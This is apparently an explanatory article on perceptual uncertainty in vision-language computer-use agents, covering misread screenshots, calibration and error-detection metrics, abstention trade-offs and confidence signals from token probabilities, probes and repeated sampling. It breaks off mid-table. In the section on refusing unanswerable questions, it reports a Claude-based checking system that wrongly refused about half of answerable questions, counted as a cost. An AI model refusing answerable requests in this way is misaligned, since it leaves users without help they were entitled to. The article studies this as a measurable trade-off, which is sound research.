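# Perceptual uncertainty and abstention in agents built on vision-language models

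## How does an agent come to misread a screen or a scene?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers turn a VLM into an agent by running it in a loop: the model receives an image and writes an action, a program carries out the action, and the model receives a new image showing the result. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and act through mouse and keyboard, and some robots work similarly from camera images. Each action depends on what the model takes the image to show. When the model gets this wrong, the error is called a misreading, and perceptual uncertainty is the chance, given the image and the model, that the reading is wrong. Researchers study whether an agent can estimate that chance, and whether it then responds sensibly, for example by zooming in or asking the user, instead of clicking anyway.

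### One step of the loop

In OSWorld, a common test of computer-use agents, the agent edits documents, browses the web and manages files on a live Ubuntu machine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes runs with a 1080p screen and at most 100 actions per task. Each click requires grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies grounding in its simplest form, predicting one click coordinate from one instruction and one screenshot.

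Suppose a user has a shopping site open on a 4K monitor, 3,840 pixels wide, and tells the agent to save the basket for later. Two icons, each 23 pixels across, sit side by side near the bottom of the page. Both show a basket, but the one with a tiny arrow inside saves the user's basket and the one with a tiny cross empties it. A large "Pay now" button is right next to them.

The model will often receive a smaller version of this screenshot, because models limit the size of the images they accept and software shrinks anything larger. For Mythos 5, Anthropic resized test screenshots to at most 2,576 pixels along a side and 4,784 tokens (the units in which a model handles its input and output, here pieces of the image). At that size, the icons are about 15 pixels across. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists default limits ranging from 10.24 megapixels for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, enough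 for a whole 4K screenshot, down to about 0.65 megapixels for Google's Gemma-4-31B. At the lowest limit, our basket icon is six pixels across and the arrow inside it is perhaps two.

The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, then cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, or patches, and turns them into tokens, each of which is a long list of numbers. Some designs, such as the one in *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also merge each two-by-two block before passing the result to the language part of the model. Anthropic's two limits fit a grid of 92 by 52 squares, each 28 pixels a side, so the shrunken icon would fill less than a third of one square. The rest of the square would contain background or part of an adjacent icon, so the details that distinguish an arrow from a cross can be lost in a list of numbers that mostly describes other things.

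Fu and colleagues measured how target size affects click accuracy in eight models. Direct clicks hit 7% of the targets that covered less than half a patch, and about 60% of those that covered a patch or more. Small targets also tend to be unlabelled icons in crowded toolbars, so size may not explain the whole gap. One of their cases isolates the effect of size better. In a chip-design program, GPT-6.1-Sol missed a 23-by-23-pixel icon named "Chip planner" in all three tries. When Fu and colleagues enlarged the same screenshot by half and changed nothing else, the model hit the icon in all three tries.

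The language part of the model takes the image tokens and the instruction and writes an answer, and the click is part of that text. Yu and colleagues gave their model 1,000 special tokens for positions along each axis, which on a 4K screen means steps of about four pixels, fine enough for a basket icon. Models in the Qwen family, a widely used Chinese series, write a coordinate digit by digit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *BAMI* that this is a weakness, because training then measures errors by digits rather than by distance. If the right position is 789, training treats 189 as a near miss, because one digit differs, and 801 as wrong in every digit, although on the screen 189 is 600 pixels off and 801 is only 12. The argument rests more on arithmetic than on experiment, but it would explain some of the clicks that land far from their target.

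The tokens for the two basket icons may by now be almost alike, but the model still has to write a coordinate, so it fills in what the image leaves open with regularities from training. If most shopping sites put the save icon on the left, the model will tend to choose the left icon. On this site, the left icon is the emptying one. The model writes its position and quite likely adds a sentence stating that it is clicking "save". That sentence would be the same whether or not any trace of the arrow had reached the tokens, so the output doesn't show that the model relied on expectation instead of the image.

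A robot that answers from a camera image goes through the same stages. If someone asks whether the pan on the stove is empty, the camera takes a frame, software shrinks it, the encoder turns it into tokens, and the model writes "yes". But while a screenshot copies the displayed pixels exactly, a camera adds blur, glare and shadow before the image reaches the model, and a kettle may block the view of the pan. *GlassGround* (2026) tests an intermediate case, in which the model must find controls on a physical screen seen through a wearable camera.

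### Four causes of a wrong action

The most basic cause is that the image lacks the evidence the agent needs. A pop-up may cover the icons, the page may not have finished loading, or a kettle may hide a pan. Shrinking a screenshot can also remove evidence, and this matters a lot in practice. An arrow that is clear in the original may be missing from the copy the model receives.

A model can also misread evidence that is there. Zhang and colleagues took 50 grounding errors made by one model, TianXi-Action-7B, and ran each case 300 times with random parts of the screenshot blacked out. Clusters of predicted clicks showed which parts of the screen were attracting the model. In 54% of the errors, a similar-looking region or a misleading association had drawn the click away, as in the two-baskets problem. (They call this "ambiguity bias", though the instruction need not be ambiguous.) In another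 20%, the model found the right element but clicked slightly beside it. In 14% it failed to recognise what the instruction named, and 12% fitted no category. Fifty errors from one small model are a small sample, and the shares may be quite different in a stronger model.

Models miss icons most often, since icons have no words to match against the instruction. *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UI-Venus-7B hit 67% of text targets in a set of professional programs but only 23% of icons.

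The model can also read the screen correctly and then reason badly. It may describe every detail accurately, including which symbol is an arrow and which is a cross, but wrongly conclude that the site saves a basket only after payment, and so click "Pay now".

Finally, the instruction may be ambiguous, which would be a problem even for a model that read the screen perfectly. "Save this" could mean the basket or the delivery address the user has just typed.

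Only missing evidence and misread evidence count as perceptual uncertainty, but some failures are hard to classify. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model fails to connect the name "Launchpad" with its icon. The model has arguably seen the icon well enough but lacks a fact about it.

### What more looking can cure

If shrinking the screenshot removed evidence that was in the original, the agent can crop that region from the original, enlarge it and read it again. This fixed the error in the "Chip planner" case. Zooming also helps when the model picks the right element but aims a little to one side, because an error of the same size in the enlarged crop corresponds to fewer pixels on the screen. However, a tight crop removes the surroundings that distinguish one panel from another.

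If the evidence isn't in the image, enlarging the image won't help, and the agent needs a new one. On a computer, it can scroll, close a pop-up or wait for the page to load. A robot can move its camera or an object in the scene, such as a kettle.

Enlarging the image is less certain to help with lookalikes. A larger view of the two baskets will help if the arrow was too small to make out. If the model relies on where save icons usually appear, it may make the same mistake at any size. A sharper picture also won't help a model that has never learned what the Launchpad icon looks like. Adding text does not clearly help either. Zhang and colleagues expanded the instruction, then added a written description of the whole screen, and found no significant gain and in some cases new errors.

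Looking again does not repair a failure of reasoning unless the new image happens to contradict the conclusion. It also does not settle what the user meant by "this", so the agent has to ask. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, states that the model asks focused questions when instructions leave room for interpretation and the answer could change the outcome. The announcement does not say whether the model also asks when it is unsure what the screen shows.

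The last option is abstention, which means withholding a click or an answer because it is too likely to be wrong. It makes sense when looking closer, taking a new image and asking are all unavailable or have failed. How soon an agent should abstain depends on what surrounds the target. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a near miss may be recoverable, while a click on an unrelated control can trigger an action nobody intended. If the click lands in the gap between the two baskets, nothing happens, and the agent can see this in the next screenshot and try again. If it empties the basket, the mistake takes the user a few minutes to undo, and if it hits "Pay now", it spends the user's money.

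All four causes produce the same kind of output, a pair of coordinates, so the agent needs some other sign that the click is doubtful, and preferably of the cause, to choose the right response.

### How often agents miss

Most of the figures for grounding come from three benchmarks, all of which count a click as correct if it lands inside the area annotators marked as the target. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks in 23 professional programs, with high-resolution screenshots and targets that take up, on average, less than 0.1% of the screen. OSWorld-G uses desktop screenshots and includes finer tasks, such as grabbing a slider handle. For 54 of its instructions, the target is not on the screen, so the right response is to refuse.

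Accuracy has risen so fast that any error rate needs a date and a model name. When *ScreenSpot-Pro* came out in 2025, the best existing model scored 18.9% on it. OpenAI now reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, and Yu and colleagues got 93.2% in their own test. Cropping can raise a model's accuracy to about the same level. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 87.3% from a single view and 90.7% with tools that include image cropping. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, received much smaller images and scored 79.3% from a single view but 93.0% with the tools. The two models differ in more than image size, so the comparison is loose, but these results are what one would expect if shrinking the images caused many of the older model's misses.

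Smaller open models remain well behind. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), guided zooming brings Qwen3-VL to 68.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 13.9 points above its result from a single view. The models in studies of uncertainty are often weaker still, as the rows from Kumar and colleagues show:

| Model | Tested by | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kumar and colleagues | 88.3% | 27.4% | 34.1% |
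| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kumar and colleagues | 44.7% | 31.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kumar and colleagues | 87.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | Kumar and colleagues | 95.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| GroundAnything | Yu and colleagues | 95.6% | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yu and colleagues | above 95.6% | 93.2% | above 81.2% |

Some of these scores are hard to interpret as measures of perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, scores half as high as a small open model on the easiest benchmark. A mismatch in how the test asked for coordinates or passed the image to the model seems a more likely explanation than poor vision. Fu and colleagues guard against this in part of their work by trying four coordinate formats and keeping the best. Studies that don't do this may count formatting errors as misreadings.

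Benchmark answer keys also contain errors. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) notes that the makers of ScreenSpot-v2 relabeled 11.3% of the original ScreenSpot samples because of wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. Its own audit of the corrected version examines clicks that miss the marked box but still validly carry out the instruction, which are much more common on web pages than elsewhere. For a model that already hits 95% of targets, such clicks could make up a fair share of the remaining misses.

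Locating things seems to be less of a solved problem in camera scenes than on screens. Yu and colleagues also tested how well models point to objects and free spots in robot and spatial tasks. GPT-6 Astra was right 86% of the time on one set of object-finding tasks and 66% on another, where a version of Yu and colleagues' own far smaller model reached 72%.

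## How is the accuracy of an agent's doubt measured?

A confidence score is any number that should be higher when the model is more likely to be right. The model may write it out when asked, or a program may compute it from the model's internals. Researchers can test the score in two ways on clicks or answers whose correctness they know, and a score can do perfectly on either test and fail the other. One test is whether the scores match how often the model is right, so that clicks with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The other is whether wrong clicks get lower scores than right ones.

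Suppose an agent makes ten clicks and eight of them are right. Score A is 0.80 for every click, which matches the agent's accuracy. Score B is overconfident, at 0.99 for each of the eight right clicks and 0.91 for each of the two wrong ones. But only score B can help the agent avoid a bad click, because it is lower for the wrong clicks than for the right ones.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Write $c$ for the confidence of a click and $y$ for its outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

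$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Score A meets this condition exactly, since all ten clicks have a confidence of 0.80 and eight are right. Score B nearly meets it at 0.99, where every click is right, but is badly off at 0.91, where every click is wrong.

Most real scores take many values, and few clicks share the same one. Researchers therefore group clicks of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of clicks in each bin:

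$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of clicks, $B_m$ is the set of clicks in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of those clicks that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, all of score B's clicks fall between 0.9 and 1. Their mean confidence is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.91) / 10 = 0.974 and their accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.174. Score A has an ECE of 0.

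These values depend on the binning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses ten bins, but *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses 15, which would put 0.91 and 0.99 in separate bins. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares accuracy with the midpoint of each bin instead of the mean confidence in it. The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

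$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

| Measure (lower is better) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 bins, mean confidence | 0 | 0.174 |
| ECE, 10 bins, midpoints | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| ECE, 15 bins, mean confidence | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.166 |

The Brier score depends on ranking as well as calibration. Here the useless score gets a slightly better Brier score because its better calibration just outweighs its worse ranking.

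A model can also look well calibrated because of the benchmark used to test it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each response from MAI-UI-8B, an open computer-use model. On ScreenSpot-v2, the average was 0.952 and the model hit 94.5% of targets, which looks like excellent calibration. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, the average was 0.939, but the model hit only 49.4% of targets. The average barely changed when accuracy fell by nearly half, so the close match on ScreenSpot-v2 was a coincidence.

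### Error detection

Error detection concerns only the order of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one right click and one wrong click at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as one half, as *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) spells out:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

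An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Eight right clicks and two wrong ones make 16 pairs of one right and one wrong click. Under score A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, while under score B the right click scores higher in all 16, so AUROC is 1. It would still be 1 if score B's two values were 0.6 and 0.1, or −3 and −7, so AUROC also works for the many scores that aren't probabilities.

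*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a real case very close to this example. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice questions about food photographs, most of them deliberately degraded, and Ferdous recorded two confidence scores for the same answers. The first was the confidence the model stated, which was almost constant at about 0.9. Because the model was right about 90% of the time, this score had an ECE of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. The second score, the mean probability of the tokens in the answer, had a worse ECE of 0.053 but an AUROC of 0.95. Choosing by ECE would therefore have selected the score that was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

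### Risk and coverage

An agent uses a score by acting only when it reaches some threshold $t$, which is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and risk is the error rate among those cases:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t,\; y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}$$

With score B, a threshold of 0.95 gives 80% coverage and zero risk, because the agent makes all eight correct clicks and neither of the two wrong ones. With score A, the agent makes all ten clicks at any threshold up to 0.80 and none at a higher threshold.

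The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Score B's curve stays at zero risk until coverage reaches 80%, then rises to 20% at full coverage. Score A's curve is a single point, at full coverage and 20% risk, because a threshold accepts or rejects tied clicks together. If the agent chose at random among the tied clicks, the expected curve would be a flat line at 20%. Real curves can come close to score B's. When Ferdous ranked the answers of the larger Qwen2-VL-7B by their token probabilities, the most confident 80% or so contained essentially no errors.

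To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They sort the clicks from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the first $k$ for every $k$, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better, and score B gets 0.03. Score A has no single AURC, because the formula needs the clicks in order and they are all tied. Its AURC is 0.03 if the software happens to list the two wrong clicks last, and 0.49 if it lists them first. So when a model's stated confidence is almost always 90%, its AURC means little unless the study explains how it broke ties.

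AURC has another weakness, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, analyse in detail: a few errors at the top of the ranking can dominate it. Suppose one score puts a wrong click first and the other wrong click last, while another score puts the two wrong clicks fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5. But AURC is 0.30 with a wrong click on top and 0.15 with both in the middle, because a wrong first click means that the curve starts at 100% risk. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy $a$:

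$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This gives 0.10 for score A and 0.02 for score B.

The difference matters when the answer key contains mistakes. Traub and colleagues examined the highest-confidence errors in an image-classification test and found that the images were very ambiguous or mislabelled. On screen benchmarks, a good confidence score should be high for valid clicks outside the marked box, but the benchmark counts those clicks as errors, so AURC would penalise the score heavily. Slightly larger boxes don't seem to change much. When Kumar and colleagues added a margin of 5 or 10 pixels around each target, the confidence score that ranked best by AUROC didn't change in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. That check wouldn't catch a valid click on a different button, though.

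For a particular use, a single point on the curve is often more informative than the area. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, report the largest coverage a model can reach at a fixed risk. Their best models answered over 70% of questions correctly, but could answer fewer than 7.5% at 1% risk when the score was the probability of the answer. Li and colleagues instead report the share of wrong clicks that abstention prevents. With a score computed from the digits of the click coordinates, withholding the least confident 10% of one model's clicks on ScreenSpot-v2 prevented 37% of its wrong clicks, and withholding 30% prevented 72%. Withholding clicks at random would prevent 10% and 30%.

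Curves also reflect accuracy, which AUROC does not measure. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best scores Kumar and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B both have an AUROC of 0.88. But Qwen hits only 27% of the targets, so if it acts on half of them, at least 45% of those clicks will be wrong even with a perfect ranking. POINTS-GUI-G hits 58%, so a perfect ranking would let it act on half without error.

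### Why ranking comes first

If a score ranks well, bad calibration is fairly easy to repair. Given some labelled clicks, a developer can fit a function that turns each score into a probability. For score B, it would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.91 into 0. No such function can help score A, because its ten identical numbers would all become the same probability. As Li and colleagues point out about their own score, an agent can apply a threshold directly to a score that ranks well, and needs to calibrate it only if it needs probabilities.

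Recalibration usually doesn't change the order of the confidence scores. Whitehead and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts all the probabilities with one fitted number, because it cannot change the risk-coverage curve. They found that rescaling each possible answer separately often improved the curve, since this can change the order. Kumar and colleagues fit a non-decreasing function on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept aside for this purpose, before they compute ECE. Their ECE values therefore measure the miscalibration that remains after recalibration, and may be much better than the values for the raw scores.

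Calibration does matter when the agent has to weigh the harm of an error against the inconvenience of a question. Suppose a wrong click wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes one. The expected loss from clicking is ten minutes times the chance of error, so the agent should click only when its confidence is above 90%. With score A it asks all ten times, which takes ten minutes. With the raw score B it never asks, because even the wrong clicks have a confidence of 0.91, and the user loses 20 minutes. With the repaired score B it asks twice, which takes two minutes. An overconfident score can therefore do more harm than a constant one if the developer takes its numbers literally, but the same score does far better than the constant one after calibration.

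### When there are few errors

AUROC compares right clicks with wrong ones, so it is undefined for a model that made no mistakes and unstable for a model that made only a few. In the ten-click example, each wrong click accounts for half of the 16 pairs. If one wrong click had scored 0.995 under score B, AUROC would have dropped from 1 to 0.5.

The usual confidence intervals can hide how few errors a score rests on. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on about 100 photographs per condition. On the clean photographs, the model made one error, for an accuracy of 99%. The AUROC of its token probabilities was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.97. Ferdous computed this interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same answers. Every sample that contains an error contains the same one, so the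 narrow interval doesn't account for how the score would change with a different error. Under heavy image compression there were about five errors, and the interval for the AUROC of stated confidence ran from 0.50 to 1.00. Ferdous calls the gap between token probabilities and stated confidence on clean photographs statistically robust because their intervals don't overlap. That seems too strong for a comparison that rests on one error, although the same gap in many other conditions makes the overall finding believable.

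The problem will get worse as agents improve. GPT-6 Astra misses fewer than 60 of the 1,272 targets in ScreenSpot-v2. Researchers need harder or much larger tests to measure the doubt of such a model.

### Refusing when there is no right answer

When the target isn't on the screen, the agent should refuse, but a test made up only of such cases would give full marks to an agent that always refuses. Researchers therefore need two rates:

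$$\text{correct refusals} = \frac{\text{refusals on unanswerable cases}}{\text{all unanswerable cases}}, \qquad \text{wrongful refusals} = \frac{\text{refusals on answerable cases}}{\text{all answerable cases}}$$

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a benchmark of 2,079 questions about images and documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of an image or rewriting the question. They report both the rate of correct refusals and the accuracy on answerable questions. On the 553 questions about science and technical subjects, a model that always refuses scores 100% on refusals and 0% on accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0% and 60.6% when it never refuses.

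Accuracy on answerable questions doesn't distinguish wrongful refusals from wrong answers, but the overall refusal rate can help separate them. In one system, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the answers of another copy and could replace them with "I don't know". The system refused 92% of the unanswerable questions in this set and 70.5% of all the questions, so it must have refused about 52% of the answerable ones.

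The same trade-off exists for clicks. *SafeGround* (2026), which tests abstention in models that click on screens, reports "power", the share of correct clicks that the threshold lets through. The remaining correct clicks are wrongly refused.

### How wrong is the click?

All the measures so far treat a click as right or wrong, but a click in the gap between two icons does less harm than a click on "Pay now". Kumar and colleagues measure severity by distance. They take the distance from the click to the centre of the target and divide it by the target's size:

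$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\lVert \text{click} - \text{target centre} \rVert}{\sqrt{\text{width} \times \text{height}}}$$

For a square target, any $d_{\text{norm}}$ below 0.5 is a hit and any above about 0.71 is a miss. To test whether a score also ranks misses by severity, Kumar and colleagues look only at the wrong clicks and take the logarithm of $1 + d_{\text{norm}}$, so that a few very large misses don't outweigh the rest. They then compute the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). They remove clicks step by step, starting with the most doubtful, and compare the average severity of those that remain with the average when the worst clicks are removed first. A lower AUSE is better, and 0 means the score ranks the misses perfectly.

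The score that was best at detecting errors was also best at ranking severity in only 2 of the 16 combinations of open model and dataset. Some of the 14 disagreements are slight. For POINTS-GUI-G on ScreenSpot-v2, two scores tie at an AUROC of 0.843, and the combination counts as a disagreement because the score listed second is better at ranking severity. Still, the best error detector may not be the right choice for a developer who most wants to avoid wild clicks.

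Distance is only a rough guide to harm. In the shopping example, the save icon is 23 pixels across, and the icon that empties the basket is 25 pixels from its centre. If the agent empties the basket by mistake, $d_{\text{norm}}$ is only about 1.1. If it hits a blank part of the page 300 pixels away, $d_{\text{norm}}$ is 13 but nothing happens.

Risk can also be calculated by counting the loss each error causes instead of counting every error as 1, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) makes explicit. The "Effective Reliability" measure from Whitehead and colleagues is a simple version. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, where the developer chooses the penalty $c$. An agent that makes all ten clicks in our example averages $(8 - 2c)/10$ points per click, which is 0.6 if the penalty is 1 and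 −1.2 if it is 10. If the penalty is above 4, an agent using score A does best by never clicking. With score B and a threshold of 0.95, the agent averages 0.8 points whatever the penalty. Whitehead and colleagues use one penalty for all wrong answers, but for a computer-use agent it would make more sense to set a much higher penalty for wrongly clicking "Pay now" than for clicking a blank part of the page.

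## Which signals can show that a click is probably wrong?

The model outputs a click as two coordinates, which don't show whether it nearly chose another icon. Signs of doubt have to come from the probabilities it assigned to the digits, its internal state while it wrote them, or further replies to the same request. Argus, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, compares 27 confidence scores based on such signs. The scores differ in how much computation and access to the model they need. Several are much better at detecting clicks that land far from the target than clicks on the wrong one of two neighbouring icons.

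### The probabilities behind the digits

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose the agent on the shopping page writes positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, as many models do. The icon that saves the basket is at horizontal position 412, and the icon that empties it is at 419. The agent writes 412. It gave the first digit a probability of 0.99, the second 0.97 and the third only 0.55. The other 0.45 for the last digit was on 9.

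The simplest scores combine these probabilities. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, 0.53 here, and other scores average them. Entropy takes into account the digits the model could have written as well as the one it did write:

$$H_k = -\sum_v p_k(v)\,\ln p_k(v)$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ at position $k$. Entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. In the example, the entropy is 0.06 for the first digit, 0.13 for the second and 0.69 for the third. Computing any of these scores requires access to token probabilities but no extra runs.

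An average over the whole reply also covers brackets, commas and any reasoning the model wrote, which can drown out doubt about the position. Li and colleagues therefore use only the coordinate digits, and they weight each digit by its place value $v_k$, which is 100, 10 or 1:

$$\text{weighted entropy} = \frac{\sum_k v_k H_k}{\sum_k v_k}$$

A mistake in the hundreds digit of a coordinate moves the click by at least 100 units, usually onto something else, while a mistake in the last digit often leaves it on the same button. Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B, an open computer-use model, in the statistics program Stata show how this affects uncertainty scores. In the correct click, the entropy of the last digit was close to the maximum, at 2.29, but that of the hundreds digit was only 0.19. In the wrong click, the last digit had an entropy of 0.27 and the hundreds digit 2.06. A plain average across the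 digits made the correct click look more doubtful (1.41 against 0.92), while weighting the digits by place value made the wrong click look more doubtful (1.90 against 0.35).

On ScreenSpot-Pro, weighted entropy reached an AUROC of 0.86 for EvoCUA-8B, 0.79 for MAI-UI-8B and 0.90 for UGround-V1-7B, compared with 0.76, 0.77 and 0.85 for the best score computed from the whole reply. Most of the gain for EvoCUA came from ignoring tokens outside the coordinates, while all of the gain for MAI-UI came from the weights. The weights are designed for models that write each digit as a separate token on a fixed scale, which not all models do.

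The weights make the signal worse in the shopping example, because the coordinates of the two baskets differ only in the last digit, which gets less than 1% of the weight. The weighted entropy is 0.07, far lower than for the correct click in Stata, although the agent is almost as likely to empty the basket as to save it. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In 619 of EvoCUA's clicks, the click and the target had the same hundreds digits, and the entropy of the tens digit ranked these clicks better (0.81) than the entropy of the hundreds digit (0.75).

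The shape of the probability distribution over a coordinate's digits may also help show that a click is wrong. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, note that digits have an order, so a model that writes 6 should give 5 and 7 more probability than 1 or 9. They placed icons at random on desktop wallpapers and asked two small models to find one of them. When a model clicked a different icon or an empty area, the probabilities often didn't follow this pattern and had, for example, separate peaks at 4 and 7. Their score is higher for a single sharp peak. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a version of this score reached 0.72 to 0.83 on ScreenSpot-Pro and ranked clicks slightly worse than the plain entropy of the digits for all three agents.

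### The model's internal state

For every token it handles, a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, called the hidden state. Kumar and colleagues average the last layer's states into one list $h$ per click. They then train a probe, a small separate model that predicts from $h$ whether the click is wrong. One of their probes, SAPLMA, is a neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Another, the semantic entropy probe, is a logistic regression, which weights the numbers in $h$, adds them up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

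$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The name comes from the original version, which was meant to use a single run to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated replies disagree. A probe adds almost no computation to a click, but the developer needs a set of labelled clicks from the same model and access to its hidden states.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a hidden state is. It compares $h$ with $\mu$, the average for right clicks, and uses their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to allow for directions in which right clicks normally vary a lot:

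$$D(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

This plain version hardly worked in Argus, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.58. A hidden state can be unusual for reasons unrelated to whether the click is right, such as an unfamiliar program. The relative version subtracts the distance to a broader background group, which largely cancels out such effects. It did better in every setting, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.86.

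Attention scores use the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the first digit was doubtful and the second draws heavily on it, these scores treat the second as more doubtful too, however probable it was by itself. The three methods in Argus, called Focus, RAUQ and UQAC, differ mainly in which of the model's many sets of attention weights they use. Despite the name "attention scores", none of them checks whether the model attended to the right part of the screenshot. They need no extra runs, but the developer has to record the attention weights at every step.

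### Further replies

A developer who can see only the model's replies can ask for more of them. Kumar and colleagues draw five extra clicks with some randomness and group those that land within 50 pixels of each other. Self-consistency counts the groups. Semantic entropy also considers their sizes, with $p_g$ as the share of clicks in group $g$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all five clicks land together, and 0.67 if three land on the save icon and two on a "Save" link at the top of the page. But the two baskets are only 25 pixels apart, so three clicks on one and two on the other would form a single group, and the entropy would be 0 despite the disagreement. A smaller tolerance would separate the baskets, but it would also split harmless clicks on different parts of one large button.

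Lexical similarity compares the replies as strings of text instead, which brings back the problem that 789 looks closer to 189 than to 801. On ScreenSpot-Pro it was close to chance for three of the four open models. Hybrid scores look at how many of the samples land near the original click. One of them, CoCoA, multiplies this share by the log-probability of the click. Another uses the share alone, so it also works without token probabilities. (*SafeGround* measures how widely the sampled clicks spread across the screen.)

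A click that moves when the input changes slightly is also suspect, because the model probably had little evidence for it. Argus includes one score from three rewordings of the instruction and another from three altered screenshots, with stronger colours, slight noise or heavier JPEG compression. Kumar and colleagues chose these three screenshot alterations from eight by testing them on only 20 tasks, so others might work better.

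Finally, the developer can prompt the model to assess its own click. To compute a score called P(True), the developer shows the model its click and asks whether it is right. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "True". This takes one extra run and access to token probabilities. The model can also state its confidence, either with the click or in answer to a follow-up question. The models in Argus had no special training for this, but the model in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) was trained to state a confidence with each click.

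### Which scores did best

The open-weight part of Argus covers four models: Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes (7B and 72B) and two models trained for screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Kumar and colleagues ran each model on ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision (a set of tasks in desktop programs), giving 16 settings. They fitted the probes and distances on 20% of the labelled clicks and tested every score on the other 80%, over 50 random splits.

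The other part covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same four datasets. These models are available only through an API, so developers can see only their output. OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities for its reasoning models, Google has switched them off for Gemini 3, and Anthropic has never offered them. This left eight scores that could be computed for these models.

The table takes the best score from each family in each setting and gives the lowest and highest of these results.

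| Family | Access needed | Extra runs | AUROC, open-weight | AUROC, API-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 0 | 0.66–0.87 | – |
| Attention | Attention weights, token probabilities | 0 | 0.69–0.85 | – |
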